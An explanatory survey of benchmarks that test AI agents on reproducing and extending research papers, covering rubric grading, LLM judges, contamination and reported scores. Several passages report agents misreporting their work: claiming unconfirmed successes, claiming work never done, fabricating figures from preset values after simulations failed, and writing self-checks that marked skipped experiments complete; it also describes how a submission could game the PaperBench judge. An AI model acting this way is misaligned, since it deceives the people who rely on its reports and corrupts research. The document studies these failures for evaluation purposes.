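Cost is their best example. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, both at high reasoning effort, each solved 38 of the 39 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. That difference matters to someone who wants to rerun the code of a thousand papers. A harder benchmark might not reveal it, because the cheaper model could fall behind on tasks that this person will never need done. The search for faulty tasks also supports the argument, because finding the faults required agents good enough to reach them.

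The scaffold findings support it less well. GPT-5.4's 51% in CORE-Agent is an ordinary accuracy score, far below the ceiling, and nearly half of the failures in that analysis came from CORE-Agent. These findings show that a benchmark can be saturated for the best agents and still separate others, but they reveal little about how the best agents differ, since Codex CLI had only three failures to study. Having so few failures also weakens the test of whether agents can recognise their own mistakes. The randomised study used other papers, so it is a reason to study computational reproduction in new ways, not to keep running CORE-Bench.

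A saturated CORE-Bench can therefore no longer rank the most capable models, but it is still useful for choosing an inexpensive agent or checking that a new version of a scaffold hasn't broken something. It also can't show whether an agent would detect that a paper's results are irreproducible, because Siegel and colleagues included only papers whose code they had run successfully. A journal checking its submissions would need an agent that can distinguish broken code from its own failure to run the code, and testing that ability requires papers whose results don't reproduce.

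## Rebuilding a paper's results from scratch with PaperBench

In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, an agent must write its own code to reproduce a paper's results, whereas CORE-Bench provides the paper's code. Starace and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need at least several days to reproduce each paper.

In the first tests, the best agents scored between 20% and 25%. They earned almost all of those points for code that looked right and matched hardly any of the papers' results. Later models have scored 40% or more, but on fewer papers and under different conditions.

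### From the paper to a graded submission

All 20 papers were talks or "spotlight" papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Starace and colleagues used GPT-4o to screen out papers that had no substantial experiment, needed several machines for training, relied on closed models such as GPT-4, or required new data from human participants. They read randomly chosen papers from the rest and contacted 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help. Because of this screening, the 20 papers are probably easier to reproduce than a typical paper from the conference.

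An attempt has five steps:

1. The agent receives the paper and an addendum, in which the paper's authors clarify missing details and rule some parts out of scope.
2. It writes code and runs experiments. It may browse the web, but not the sites on a blacklist for that paper, which includes the authors' own code and any other replications online.
3. It submits a folder of code with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which must regenerate all the results.
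4. The harness copies the submission to a clean machine with one graphics processor and runs the script.
5. A language model grades the code and the script's output against a rubric, a detailed list of requirements for that paper.

The addendum deals with vagueness in papers, which Kohler and colleagues found was the most common reason for mismatched results in social science. It also makes the task somewhat easier than working from the published paper alone.

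The clean rerun guards against made-up results. Without it, an agent could type the published numbers into a results file, and a grader might take them for real output. The judge therefore counts only results in files that the script created or changed during the rerun. A program that prints the published numbers during the rerun might still get through, because the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in the grading.

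PaperBench allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average. Few of them can have included a paper's full experiments.

A program searches the agents' logs for blacklisted web addresses, and a person reviews each match. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs (1.5%) and scored them zero. Six were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek R1 and one by GPT-4o. The search would miss a copy of the code at an address that isn't on the list, and it can't detect code that a model memorized during training.

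### Why the agent never sees the rubric

The rubric lists hundreds of things a good reproduction should contain. An agent that could read the rubric could write code to satisfy each line without understanding the paper. Starace and colleagues hide the rubric to prevent this overfitting, so the agent has to work out which experiments matter.

The agent cannot see the rubric during its attempt. However, OpenAI released the rubrics with the rest of the benchmark, so people who build agents can read them, and later models may have trained on them.

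### How the rubric produces a score

A rubric is a tree of requirements. The top one is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. This splits into the individual contributions, which split into increasingly specific requirements. The lowest requirements, called leaves, are narrow enough for an expert who knows the paper to check each in under 15 minutes. The judge marks every leaf as a pass or a fail.

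Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then checked and corrected it, which took several weeks per paper. Starace and colleagues also tried generating rubrics with models such as o1, but these rubrics were unreliable.

The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves of three types. The examples below come from a paper about predicting what a language model will forget when someone updates it:

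| Type | Leaves | What the judge decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | Does the code look like a correct implementation? | There is code to generate a model's answers on a test set and score them |
| Execution | 4,076 | Did the script run this experiment successfully? | The script ran one forecasting method on every model and dataset and recorded the scores |
| Result match | 566 | Does the output agree with the paper? | Removing one part of the method lowers the average score |

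A result can match the paper's without being the same number. In the last example, the agent only has to find that the score falls.

The number of leaves varies widely between papers. One paper has 1,963 and another has 69, but every paper counts equally in the final average. Starace and colleagues argue that thousands of separate requirements partly make up for having only 20 papers, but this benefit is limited because many leaves pass or fail together. For example, a submission with no `reproduce.sh` fails every execution and result-match leaf.

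Each requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to the others under the same heading. The score of a heading is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here s is the score of each item under the heading and w is its weight. The calculation starts with the leaves, which score 1 or 0, and works up to the top of the tree.

Consider an invented paper with two contributions. Contribution 1 has a weight of 2 and contribution 2 has a weight of 1:

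| Leaf | Weight within its contribution | Contribution 1 | Contribution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Execution | 1 | Pass | Fail |
| Result match | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Score | | 2/4 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The total is (2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.25) / 3 = 41.7%. The agent wrote code for both contributions and ran one of the experiments, but reproduced none of the paper's results.

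Starace and colleagues chose to give this kind of partial credit. Replication means matching a paper's results, so they could have graded only result matches, but then most agents would score close to zero and the benchmark would not show gradual progress. They could also have graded only the code, but it is often impossible to tell whether code is correct without running it. The drawback of combining the types is that an agent that scores 41.7% has not necessarily reproduced 41.7% of the paper's results. Readers need the scores for each type of leaf to work out how much it reproduced.

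### How the language model grades

Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built SimpleJudge, an LLM judge that grades each leaf separately. The judge receives the paper, the addendum, some of the neighbouring requirements and the submission. If the submission is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance to the leaf and reads at most the top ten. It then describes what a correct solution should look like, compares that description with what it found in the submission and gives a verdict.

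To test the judge, the team made a second benchmark, JudgeEval. It consists of partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the team compared the judge's grades with the human ones.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of leaves passed by the judge that people also passed. Recall is the share of leaves passed by people that the judge also passed. F1 is high only if both are high:

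F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team tried five models as the judge:

| Judge | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
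| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The team chose o3-mini, which was almost as good as o1 and much cheaper. It was best at judging result matches and worst at judging code. This is unfortunate because agents earned nearly all their points for code and almost none for results.

### What the judge's errors do to a score

The accuracy of o3-mini was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about 17% of leaves. Some mistaken passes and mistaken fails cancel out, so this doesn't make the final score wrong by 17 points. If errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, chance would move the score of a submission with 400 equally weighted leaves by about 2 points.

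Errors can also shift scores systematically. Suppose the judge misgrades 17% of the leaves a submission satisfies and 17% of those it fails. A submission that deserves 20% would then score about 0.20 × 0.83 + 0.80 × 0.17 = 30%, while one that deserves 80% would score about 70%. The judge would overrate weak submissions and underrate strong ones, and adding more leaves would not correct this.

The real judge's errors can't be spread this evenly. With a 17% rate of mistaken passes, even an empty submission would score 17%, yet several agents averaged less than 5%. The judge evidently makes fewer of these mistakes on hopeless attempts, and probably more on submissions with a lot of plausible code, which the better agents produce.

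JudgeEval covers only five papers, and it doesn't test whether an agent could deliberately fool the judge. Starace and colleagues suggest testing this in future work. Such a test matters more now that Luo and colleagues have found that some newer models often take shortcuts on other benchmarks.

### How much verdicts vary

SimpleJudge can also give different verdicts on the same submission. Evaluators often try to prevent this by using a fixed version of a model and setting its temperature to zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested this approach by having four judges each compare the same chatbot answers ten times. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed from run to run, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

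Most of this variation disappeared in the totals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top-ranked models were the same in all ten runs. With the two less stable judges, both versions of Claude Sonnet, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and using more than one judge.

PaperBench also averages many verdicts, so random changes in them should usually have little effect on its totals, unless they affect a leaf with a large weight. In the invented example above, the result-match leaf for contribution 1 is worth a third of the total, so changing that one verdict would raise the score from 42% to 75%.

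A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, also on comparing answers. Two were highly consistent between runs but strongly favoured answers in a particular position. Judges could also do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a test based on people's preferences and 20th on one based on objective correctness. A model's record as a judge elsewhere is therefore little reason to trust it on PaperBench without running JudgeEval.

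Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement with people makes judges look better than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. In PaperBench, random verdicts agreed with the human graders on 48% of leaves and o3-mini agreed on 83%, so o3-mini covered about two thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

### What agents scored in April 2025

Starace and colleagues tested six models, giving each up to 12 hours and three attempts per paper. The main scaffold, BasicAgent, gave the model a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and let it stop when it considered the work finished.

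Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early. Some runs ended with the model saying that it had finished, and others with a problem it said it couldn't solve. The team therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and told the model at each turn to take only the next step. It tested three of the models in both:

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
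|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | – |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The new scaffold nearly doubled o1's score and more than tripled o3-mini's, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost about five points, which moved it from well ahead of o1 to well behind. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They think Claude might have come first if they had removed the option to stop without changing the prompts.

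Scores also varied a lot between attempts. On one paper, o3-mini in IterativeAgent scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Averaging over 20 papers evens out much of this variation, but one attempt at one paper is weak evidence of an agent's ability.

The scores for each type of leaf show where the points came from:

| Agent | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
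| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |

The new scaffold kept o1 from stopping early, so it wrote more code and more than doubled its score for code. Its score for running experiments didn't improve, and it still matched none of the papers' results. Giving it 36 hours instead of 12 raised its overall score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

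As a rough estimate from these figures, code-development leaves carry a little over half the weight in a typical rubric. An agent that wrote all the code correctly but never ran it could therefore score more than 50%.

### How people did on the same task

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the team assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT but, like the AI agents, could not use the authors' code.

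On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The team left out the fourth paper because the human attempt ended after 24 hours.

The difference was largest in the later stages. In a 36-hour run, o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours. This fits the logs, where Starace and colleagues saw models write sensible plans and then fail to carry them out.

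The comparison uses the best of three human attempts but o1's average, which favours people. Some people also had a faster graphics processor. But o1 had almost stopped improving, so more time would probably not have closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covers only three papers.

The best human attempts scored 72.4% for code development and 20.4% for execution, but only 8.9% for matching results. The human score of 41.4% is therefore a more realistic estimate than 100% of what an expert would achieve in a week, although the participants used the AI assistants of early 2025.

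### The lighter Code-Dev version

PaperBench Code-Dev skips the rerun and grades only the code-development leaves. The agent doesn't need to run experiments, so it doesn't need a GPU, and both the attempt and the grading are cheaper.

With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. It scored 43.3% on the code development part of the full test, so the two versions seem to measure the quality of its code in the same way. Its overall score was lower because of the experiments it failed to run and the results it failed to match.

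Starace and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between o1's scores on the two versions. Squaring this gives 0.23, so Code-Dev scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores. The best-fitting line is:

full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

For an average Code-Dev score of 43.4%, this predicts a full score of 24.5%, which is almost exactly right. But predictions for individual attempts can be far off. The correlation also comes from a single model, so it doesn't show whether Code-Dev would rank different models in the same order as the full test. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication.

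Code-Dev scores depend entirely on the kind of leaf that the judge grades least accurately. Code-Dev doesn't rerun the code, so an agent can get credit for a program that looks right but would crash immediately.

### Scores since April 2025

OpenAI continued to report PaperBench scores when it released new models, but it changed the test. Its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported scores only for models without web access, because information about the papers is available online. o4-mini scored 24%, o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 18%. With a browser, o1 had scored 24.4% in IterativeAgent, so losing web access seems to have made little difference, unless other changes made up for it.

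In August 2025 OpenAI switched to a subset of ten papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. GPT-5 scored 24% on this subset. This score isn't comparable with o4-mini's earlier 24%, because the ten papers may be easier or harder than the full 20.

Scores on the subset then rose quickly. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 34% at "high" reasoning effort and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% at "extra high". The higher effort may account for part of the increase. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one point less than Codex-Max, but at "high" effort. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex, run at "extra high", then beat both.

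Researchers outside OpenAI have tested more recent models, but on even fewer papers. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used three papers and the OpenCode scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex all scored about 60%. On the same three papers in 2025, o1 averaged 25% with IterativeAgent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 22% with BasicAgent.

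Newer models are almost certainly better at this task, but the 60% is a weak measure of how much better. It leaves out attempts that produced no valid submission, which raises the average. The judge was GPT-4o mini, which had an F1 of 0.59 on JudgeEval, not far above the 0.49 for random verdicts. A judge that makes so many mistakes tends to give good and bad submissions similar scores, so it could hide differences between the three models.

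Salle and colleagues studied how the scaffold handles long tasks, in which an agent can produce more text than its model can take in at once. The scaffold then replaces the earlier record with a summary, a step called compaction. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 38% when the OpenCode scaffold did this after every 160,000 tokens, and about 60% when it waited until 260,000 tokens or more. The threshold made little difference to the other two models, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 59% to 43% when the scaffold deleted the model's earlier reasoning before summarising. Each score comes from about six attempts, so the exact differences are uncertain, but a scaffold setting that few evaluators report may matter as much as a change of model.

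| Model | Score | Papers | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 24.4% | 20 | IterativeAgent, web access, o3-mini as judge |
| o4-mini | 24% | 20 | No web access |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 10 | No web access, high effort |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 40% | 10 | No web access, extra-high effort |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 39% | 10 | No web access, high effort |
| GPT-5.4 | About 60% | 3 | OpenCode, valid submissions only, GPT-4o mini as judge |

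The increase from 24% to 40% on the ten-paper subset is the best evidence of progress because OpenAI ran both tests on the same papers. The increase from 24% in the first row to 60% in the last is weaker evidence because the papers, the scaffold, the judge and the way of counting failures also changed.

None of these later scores separates credit for code from credit for matching the paper's results, so they don't show whether newer agents have overcome the main weakness of the 2025 ones. *PaperBenchX* (2026), which tests agents on 93 tasks from several scientific fields, suggests that they have only partly done so. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it scored above 90%, the benchmark's threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. Its tasks and rubrics differ from PaperBench's, so the 59% can't be compared with a PaperBench score.

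### Contamination and the held-out papers

The papers are now more than two years old, and the authors' code for nearly all of them is online. In April 2025 Starace and colleagues thought the papers were too recent for most models to have learned the code in training, but they expected learned code to become a problem with later models. Banning the authors' website or switching off the browser doesn't help if the model has already learned the code.

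A model that had memorized the authors' code could earn many code-development points, which make up over half of a typical rubric, even if it was no better at running experiments. The memorized code would not be enough for a perfect score. Starace and colleagues found that the authors' code was often incomplete or had bugs, and none of it came with the required `reproduce.sh` script.

Models also learn about a paper from later papers, tutorials and software that use its methods. Whether this should count as contamination is debatable, since human experts also know older methods better, and an agent that uses such knowledge is doing what a researcher would do. But tests on old papers will overestimate how well an agent can rebuild a new paper from its text alone.

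Some indirect evidence points to such an effect. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave several agents an hour and one graphics processor to replicate papers from different years. Every agent did worse on newer papers. The researchers suggest that the training data contain less about those papers, but also note that newer papers tend to use more computing power, which makes their experiments harder to scale down. The results don't show how much each factor contributes.

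OpenAI has a set of held-out PaperBench papers for internal use, which could help answer this question. As with GSM1k, OpenAI could run models from before mid-2024 on the held-out and public papers to check that the two sets are equally hard, and then see whether newer models do worse on the held-out ones. Starace and colleagues published scores only for the public papers, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

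## Reproduction tests in other fields and the step to open-ended research

PaperBench covers only machine learning, and CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code its designers had already run. Newer tests use papers from physics, biomedicine, psychology and other social sciences, and some include papers whose authors released no code. Other tests measure whether an agent can go beyond known results and do its own research.

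### Five tests and their best results

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 physics papers from 11 subfields. Agents get the paper and a description of the required output, and must write all the code themselves. *ClaroAI-Bench* covers 35 biomedical papers, 33 of them computational. Agents must find each paper's data and code, rebuild the software environment and rerun the analysis.

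*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* reports a preregistered test on 16 papers that *Psychological Science* published in 2025. All 16 had passed the journal's reproducibility check by human reviewers. Agents tried to reproduce every paper both with and without the authors' code.

The other two tests are RECLAIM, which uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and ReplicatorBench, which involves testing social-science claims on new data.

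| Test | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Paper and instructions | Over 90% on all four parts of the grade | No successes; the best average score was 34% |
| RECLAIM | Paper and whatever its authors released | One chosen result, within a tolerance, from an experiment the agent ran | 41% of papers with code, data and trained models; 27% without the models; 15% without code |
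| Psychology test | Paper and data, with or without code | Every number in a group of related results matches | 73% of groups with code; 41% without |
| ClaroAI-Bench | Paper; the agent looks for the data and code | Results agree with the paper's claims | 20 of 33 papers |
| ReplicatorBench | Paper and claim, then new data and usually code | Same verdict as the human replicators | 77% of 39 claims |

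These percentages measure different things. PRBench's 34% includes partial credit, while RECLAIM counts whole papers and the psychology test counts groups of numbers. The tests also used different models. PRBench's best agent used GPT-5.3-Codex, which is several releases old, and RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost.

### What the authors' code adds

The psychology test gives the clearest evidence on the value of code, because the same agents worked on the same papers under both conditions:

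| Agent | With the authors' code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 41.3% |

Having the code added about 30 points to each agent's score. Under the looser scoring rule, the two agents were never more than four points apart. Which agent came first with the code depended on the rule. Under the stricter rule, GPT-5.5 fell to 57.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 69.9%. For about 55% of the values, the stricter rule required more precision than the paper reported.

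The agents reproduced between 30% and 87% of the groups of numbers, depending on the paper. Results from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so with only 16 papers, the uncertainty in the averages is larger than the study's intervals of about 3.5 points either way. The agents could also see the published numbers. To discourage copying, the researchers required a record of the command that produced each value, but they acknowledge that this can't rule copying out.

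Code helps so much because it records decisions that a paper may leave out. A paper might report excluding careless participants without giving the exact rule. An agent without the code has to guess the rule, and a wrong guess can change every number in a table. Kohler and colleagues found the same problem in their test on social-science papers.

An agent can also misread what the paper does include. In one PRBench task, a paper on the forces between quarks used the letter k for a quantity called string tension. The agent replaced the paper's equations with a more modern version, in which the similar-looking letter κ stands for something else, and then confused the two symbols. Access to the authors' code would probably have prevented this mistake.

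The drop in *RECLAIM* from 41% to 15% is harder to interpret, because the papers with code were different from those without it. The strongest agent overall, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers that came with everything, 9 of 33 that lacked the trained model, and 4 of 33 that lacked code. The difference between the first and last results is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the first two could be. For the other three agents, a missing trained model made little difference.

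RECLAIM's agents failed on most papers even when they had the code, data and trained models, whereas the best agents now solve nearly all of CORE-Bench. This is probably partly because RECLAIM's agents ran on weaker models. They also had to get the code working on a computer cluster unlike the ones the authors had used, and some software packages had no ready-made version for its processors. For seven papers, a setting in the released files differed from the one in the paper.

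More computing time would not have solved most of these problems, because the agents used only 18% of the time available to them across all 400 attempts. Their most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to implement the paper's method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers.

The agents' own reports were also unreliable. They claimed success in 128 attempts, but the LLM judge confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes but had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 but had 27. Three people graded the same attempts without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge's verdicts agreed with theirs about as well as PaperBench's judge agreed with its human graders.

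In *ClaroAI-Bench*, papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high for reproduction as papers with restricted material. An agent can't rerun an analysis of patient records, for example, if it isn't allowed to see them. Results also varied with the scaffold. Claude Code with all its tools reproduced 20 of the 33 computational papers, while an agent with only a command line reproduced none. The difference is so large that the simpler agent may have lacked something basic. With only 33 papers, the 95% interval for Claude Code's success rate runs from 42% to 76%.

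### Understanding a physics paper and getting its numbers

PRBench separates understanding a method from carrying it out. Physicists at Peking University first reproduced each paper, and another expert checked their work. The physicists chose papers that describe their methods in detail and whose calculations finish within a few hours. A failure on PRBench is therefore more likely to be the agent's fault than a failure on a benchmark whose papers nobody has reproduced.

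An AI grader compares the agent's work with the experts' and combines four marks:

score = 0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

"Method" is whether the agent identified the right formulas and algorithms, and "completeness" is whether it handed in everything required. The best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, got these marks:

| Part | Mark | Points towards the total |
|---|---|---|
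| Method | 78% | 3.9 |
| Code | 43% | 12.9 |
| Data | 21% | 12.6 |
| Completeness | 92% | 4.6 |

A quarter of its 34 points came from describing the method and submitting the right files. The same model scored 28.5% in the OpenCode scaffold. Qiu and colleagues ran six agents three times on every task, and no run scored above 90% on all four parts.

Many of the errors were small and produced no error message. In one task, the agent left out a factor of i, the square root of −1, and the program returned no usable numbers. In another, it skipped a step in a standard calculation, which moved a laser pulse almost entirely outside the period the output covered. A physicist might catch such mistakes by testing the program on a simple case with a known answer. Qiu and colleagues found that the agents hardly ever did this.

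Some agents made up data after their simulations failed. One agent wrote most of a simulation of a quantum material, then bypassed it and drew the figures from formulas with preset values. The instructions forbade this, but the agent seems to have lost track of them during a long run. A grader that checked only for files in the right format would have accepted the result.

### Testing a claim on new data

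An agent that replicates a social-science claim has to find new data before it can analyse anything. In ReplicatorBench, this was the hardest part. Human replicators had found suitable data online for 19 claims. GPT-5 found at least one of their sources for 12 of these claims, and all of their sources for only three. It may be somewhat better at finding data than this suggests, because the grader compares web addresses with a list and would reject a different but equally suitable dataset.

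ReplicatorBench then supplies the new data so that a failed search doesn't ruin the later stages. In the main test it also supplies code, which the agents translated into Python where necessary. The 77% therefore measures how well GPT-5 ran and interpreted a largely prepared replication. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld the code, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human replicators' less often.

GPT-5 gave the same verdict as the humans on 30 of 39 claims (95% Wilson interval: 62% to 87%). An agent that called every claim replicable would agree on 20, or 51%. GPT-5 mini agreed on only 19, yet an LLM judge gave it 87 out of 100 for interpreting the results. The judge seems to have scored reasonable-looking reports highly even when their conclusions were wrong.

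### Matching a result without the method

In all the tests above, the agent follows a method that somebody else devised. *NatureBench* (2026) instead gives the agent a scientific problem and its data, and the agent tries to match or beat the published result without seeing the paper or its method. The 90 tasks come from papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, on subjects such as proteins, cells and molecular design.

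Because the papers use different measures, the benchmark calculates a relative gap:

g = d × (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

Here d is 1 if a higher score is better and −1 if a lower one is. If the published accuracy is 0.80 and the agent reaches 0.84, g is 0.05. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, equalled or beat the published result on 43 tasks (47.8%) and beat it by more than 10% on 16 (17.8%).

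The 10% threshold is impossible to reach on some measures. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.95, even a perfect score would improve on it by only about 5%. The 17.8% may therefore understate how often the agent found a clearly better method.

Two other features of the setup could make the agents look better than they are. The agents could submit repeatedly and see each score on the hidden test data, so some of the best scores may partly reflect luck. The models are also newer than the papers, so their training data may include better methods published since, which the agents could use even without web search.

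Successful agents rarely invented anything. In 45.5% of the successes that passed a check for shortcuts, they turned the scientific problem into a familiar kind of prediction task. The most common cause of failure was choosing the wrong method.

The benchmark's designers also gave two models the source papers and told them to reproduce the published methods. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it met the stricter standard of equalling or beating the result on 33. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 21 and 24. The designers used the reproduction runs to look for faulty tasks, not to measure ability. An agent that is free to choose its method can also pick one that is easier to run. Still, the comparison suggests that an agent can match a result with its own method even when it can't reproduce the original one.

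### Two research questions without an answer key

A NatureBench agent still has a score to improve. In much of research, people also have to decide what to measure and what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method they call shadow evaluation:

1. The team found two AI papers that their authors had submitted to a conference but not yet made public.
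2. The authors wrote down each paper's central question without hinting at promising approaches.
3. An agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days to write its own paper on each question. It had $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and full access to the web.
4. One or two of the original authors reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer matches what the model expects. The agents couldn't look up the authors' findings and couldn't have learned them in training.

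Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first scored 2 ("Reject") and the second scored 1 ("Strong Reject").

The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the tests, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

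The agents struggled when those ideas did not work at once. They tested the ideas on small datasets, either hand-picked or synthetic, and then abandoned them. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

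The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. In response, the agents added caveats and scaled back their claims, but they never started again with a different approach. Both had time to do so and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have released the reviews and other materials where they can. They also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the specific faults the reviewers found, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts, don't depend much on a reviewer's preferences.

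OpenClaw crashed repeatedly, erasing some of the agents' working memory, so the team reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent did better by finding real data to work with, but it used its whole budget in about two days and again produced no original contribution. The study is good evidence that these agents could do the engineering for a research project and still make poor research decisions. Two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

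### Follow-up papers by newer models

A larger test gives agents more guidance. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, mostly from US national laboratories. The scientists also set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents received the original papers, the code and data, and the full list of conditions, with no time limit.

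None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. Only 21 passed the integrity check, including 11 of the 15 by GPT-6 Astra. In 68 papers, the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception in their agents' final papers. The integrity check in *Into the Unknown* also covers accidental faults, such as a mismatch between the paper and its code, so failing it doesn't always mean the agent was dishonest.

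The zero partly reflects strict grading. An agent could fail because it left out a required record, and 128 of the papers had missing or inadequate files or records. If meeting 90% of the scientific success conditions were enough, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers would pass that part of the test. GPT-6 Astra also judged the test, which is a reason for caution about its lead over the other agents.

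Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts and found that the agent checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then used the same schedule to check whether it had finished, so the check showed everything as complete.

The newest models still have similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task taken from Epoch's own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

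### A test that expires

Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent a training method that researchers have already discovered but the models have not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first version. It uses Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a 2026 method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agent has to find a new method that improves a model as much as SDPO does.

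The score is the share of the human method's gain that the agent achieves. If the human method raised a model's accuracy by 20 points and the agent's method raised it by three, the agent would score 15%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of two models that did not know the method, scored 15%. Claude Fable 5 scored 2%, according to Owen's full report. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Claude Fable 5's low score may not show what Anthropic's models could do at the time, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

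Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Their training data already included the method, so their scores can't establish whether they had become better at inventing methods or were partly reproducing this one from training.

Like SWE-rebench's coding problems, a recent discovery is a valid test only for models trained before it became public. Epoch AI can choose a newer method for the next round, but that method may be easier or harder to find. The shadow evaluations have the same limit. The paper on personas has since become public, so future models may learn its findings in training.

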